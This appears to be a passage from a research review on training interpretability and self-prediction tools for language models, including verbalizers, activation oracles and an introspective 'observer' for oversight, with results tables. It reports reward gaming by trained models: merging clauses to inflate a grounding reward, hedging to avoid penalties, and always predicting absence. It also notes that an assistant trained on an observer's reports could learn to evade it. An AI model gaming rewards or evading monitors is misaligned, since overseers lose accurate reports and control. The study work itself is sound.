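### Training on grounded claims or a judge's opinion

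An obvious remedy is to reward the verbalizer for the property that reconstruction neglects. Dingeto did this with the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using a reward for clauses that the reconstruction depended on. One version used rejection sampling, which generates several explanations and trains on the best, and the other used reinforcement learning. Both raised the reward. The separate audit, which alters one claim at a time, found almost no change in the share of grounded claims:

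| Verbalizer | Threshold 0.02 | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 4.2% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| After rejection sampling | 4.6% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

All the differences are within the margin of error. Text statistics suggest that the verbalizer restructured its sentences, merging the units that the reward counted.

In an invented example, an explanation has three clauses, "This is a Korean court chronicle", "It mentions King Jungjong" and "It gives a date in November". The reconstruction depends only on the first, so one clause in three is grounded. If the verbalizer merges them into "a Korean court chronicle that mentions King Jungjong and gives a date in November", the explanation makes the same claims, but its only clause is grounded. The audit has low sensitivity and could have missed a small improvement, but the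 restructuring accounts for the higher reward even if there was no improvement.

Bauer and colleagues tried to improve a finished activation oracle with a language-model judge. They first used preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. It was unstable, and the oracle often collapsed into giving much the same answer to everything. They then used reinforcement learning with a rubric that asked whether the answer

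- changed when the activations came from a meaningfully different context
- was specific and falsifiable
- added any insight
- avoided obvious errors
- followed the instructions.

Some test scores rose and others fell, and the team wasn't confident that the new oracle was more useful. They attribute this to the judge, which couldn't reliably tell good answers from bad ones even with an explicit rubric. The first criterion doesn't depend much on the judge's ability to assess quality, but an oracle could meet it by making up something different for each activation. The team still considers reinforcement learning promising if someone can build a better judge.

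Bazzani and Mossing had more success by giving the judge a narrower task and training against it only briefly. After 500 steps of training, they trained three NLAs for 50 more, adding a reward for claims the judge could verify from the text and a penalty for claims it could show to be false. Verifiable claims became substantially more accurate. When they had used the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, which made them less likely to be wrong.

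The reward was closely tied to accuracy on checkable claims, so the gain in accuracy is less informative than the results of the other tests. The NLAs did about as well on those tests as before, except that they became less sensitive to steering, possibly because a concept added by steering isn't in the text, and a judge that checks claims against the text could penalise the verbalizer for reporting it. Such a reward may make explanations describe the input more accurately but the activation less accurately.

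### Training on what the model actually did

The CHIVE pipeline edits a prompt and measures how the model's behaviour changes, which provides a different kind of training label. Karvonen and colleagues used these results to train models to predict their own behaviour. Each model is given one of its own conversations and a question, such as whether renaming the parameters would change its description of a function's range, and learns to answer "Yes" or "No". These models don't explain activations, but the experiment tests whether training on a checkable outcome teaches something general.

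Training used about 37,000 questions for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Claude Opus had investigated the smaller model, so training could simply have passed on Opus's skill. The larger model investigated itself, which rules this out.

The team then tested both models on hints, which had no part in the training. A prompt contained either a user's opinion about a moral conflict or a cue such as a professor's supposed answer to an exam question. The model had to say whether its answer would change without the hint. The accuracies below follow from the published rates of true and false positives, and guessing would score 50%:

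| Model | Hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8, reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam cue | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Exam cue | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Accuracy rose in all four cases, though by very different amounts. The larger model learned more than its figures show, because it answered "No" too often even when it ranked the cases well. Opus had an advantage on the exam questions, where answers were more likely to be correct when the hint made no difference.

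Both models also improved on new CHIVE investigations, including some based on conversations from PETRI, an automated tool for provoking bad behaviour. Their AUCs on these investigations were within 0.03 of Opus's. When the team restored the claims its quality filters had removed, the trained models did slightly better than Opus, mostly on behaviours with vague causes.

A model could make these predictions by learning its own habits from the training data, as an outsider could, or by using information about its internal state. Only the second would be privileged access. To test which was happening, the team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then trained both on equivalent claims about Llama. A model with privileged access should predict itself better than the other model can, but neither did.

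Training also changes a model, so the model may describe itself as it was before training. The team tested a variant of Qwen3-8B trained with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost the same, but its predictions were no better. The training generalised, but there is no sign that it taught the models to read their own internals.

### A different answer on privileged access

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It gives Qwen3.6-27B an added "observer" role that answers questions about what the same model did or would do as an assistant. The observer first learned to imitate answers by Claude Haiku 4.5. For half of these, Haiku saw five of the assistant's responses to a prompt and wrote down what at least four had in common. For the rest, the assistant followed a secret instruction, such as "talk like a pirate", and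 the observer had to describe the assistant's behaviour without seeing the instruction.

Reinforcement learning followed, partly on CHIVE-style questions. The observer predicted how often a behaviour would occur after an edit, and its reward was

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the observer's prediction and y is the measured rate, adjusted slightly because it comes from only ten samples. The score depends only on p and y, so the observer can't raise it by sounding convincing. If y is 0.2, a prediction of 0.3 scores 0.99 and a prediction of 0.9 scores 0.51.

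The tests covered five kinds of misbehaviour that were not in the training data. In one case, a user asked whether it was wrong not to tip for a takeaway. The assistant said no in 14 of 15 samples, but yes in 4 of 5 after the user said they thought it was wrong. The observer had to detect from a single conversation that the user's opinion had changed the answer. The observer's average AUC was 0.907. The averages for the other methods were 0.828 for GLM-5.3 (a larger model that read the transcript), 0.796 for an activation oracle and 0.776 for asking the assistant directly.

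Imitation alone had already reached about 0.90, so the reward for measured outcomes didn't produce this result. Reinforcement learning helped only when the observer reasoned before answering, raising its AUC from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as GLM-5.3's. The imitation data drew heavily on sampled behaviour, but a language model wrote the answers, and at least 15% of the secret-instruction examples appear to quote the wrong response.

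Two larger models trained on the same data averaged only 0.684 and 0.647. The paper takes this as evidence of privileged access, but I doubt that it is. On a test of plain falsehoods, such as claiming to be human, GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 from the transcript without any special training, while the two trained outside models scored between 0.52 and 0.63. The evidence was in the text, so something other than a lack of access to Qwen's internals must have caused their failure. The outside models in CHIVE's test are a better comparison because they approached or matched Opus.

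*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) did find that models have an advantage in explaining themselves. It trained models to describe SAE features and tested them on 1,550 other features. The best explanations of a model's features came from that model or a close variant. Karvonen and colleagues note that the same study found privileged access on hints with the same two models they used. They can't explain the difference, but suggest that the effect may be fragile or may need more data when the questions are more varied.

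### The same investigations with a written answer

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their behaviour, which would be more useful because an explanation can name a cause that nobody thought to test. Each training example was the investigator's report, with proposed causes, supporting experiments and rejected hypotheses. The reports cite measured results, but their accounts of the causes are a language model's interpretations, and the team expects many of them to be partly wrong.

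On the hint tests, the larger model's accuracy at reporting whether the hint had affected its answer rose from 59% to 68%. Qwen3-8B only learned to cite the hint more often. After training, it cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't.

The team then asked five other models to predict the effects of prompt edits with the help of the explanations. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Those from the trained models helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A strong predictor already does well from the transcript, so a misleading explanation can reduce its accuracy more. A researcher who used only a weak predictor would have concluded that the training worked.

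This is the closest available comparison between a measured label and a written account, since both came from the same investigations. The comparison is imperfect because writing an explanation is also much harder than answering yes or no.

### When a measured label is not enough

Rewarding a verbalizer using a measured label doesn't guarantee that it becomes accurate. In experiments on Pythia-160M, Dingeto could check exactly which words were in the text and rewarded the verbalizer directly for true statements. The verbalizer's precision still stayed at around 0.6, while a probe reached about 0.8 at the same recall, so training hadn't taught the verbalizer to express what the activation contained.

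A model can also learn a shortcut to a correct label. Dingeto trained classifiers to detect 512 mostly rare words in the target model's activations, and the classifiers achieved a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent. New probes showed that the words were no easier to read than before. Giving more weight to the rare positive cases fixed the problem.

These failures were visible because the final test was separate from the training objective. That separation is less clear in *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trained a model to describe SAE features by rewarding descriptions that accurately indicated when each feature was active. Two rounds of this training raised all three test scores above those from imitation alone. The reward came from real activations, but at least some of the tests measured much the same thing as the reward. A stricter test would check the descriptions on ordinary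 text.

The clearest successes, CHIVE's predictions and the observer, were also tested on questions with a few fixed answers, which made it impossible to merge clauses or add hedges. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* did not test the accuracy of the observer's free-form answers, so it doesn't show that the same approach would make written explanations more accurate.

The paper also found that training the observer made the assistant easier to monitor by other methods. Even so, it advises against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.
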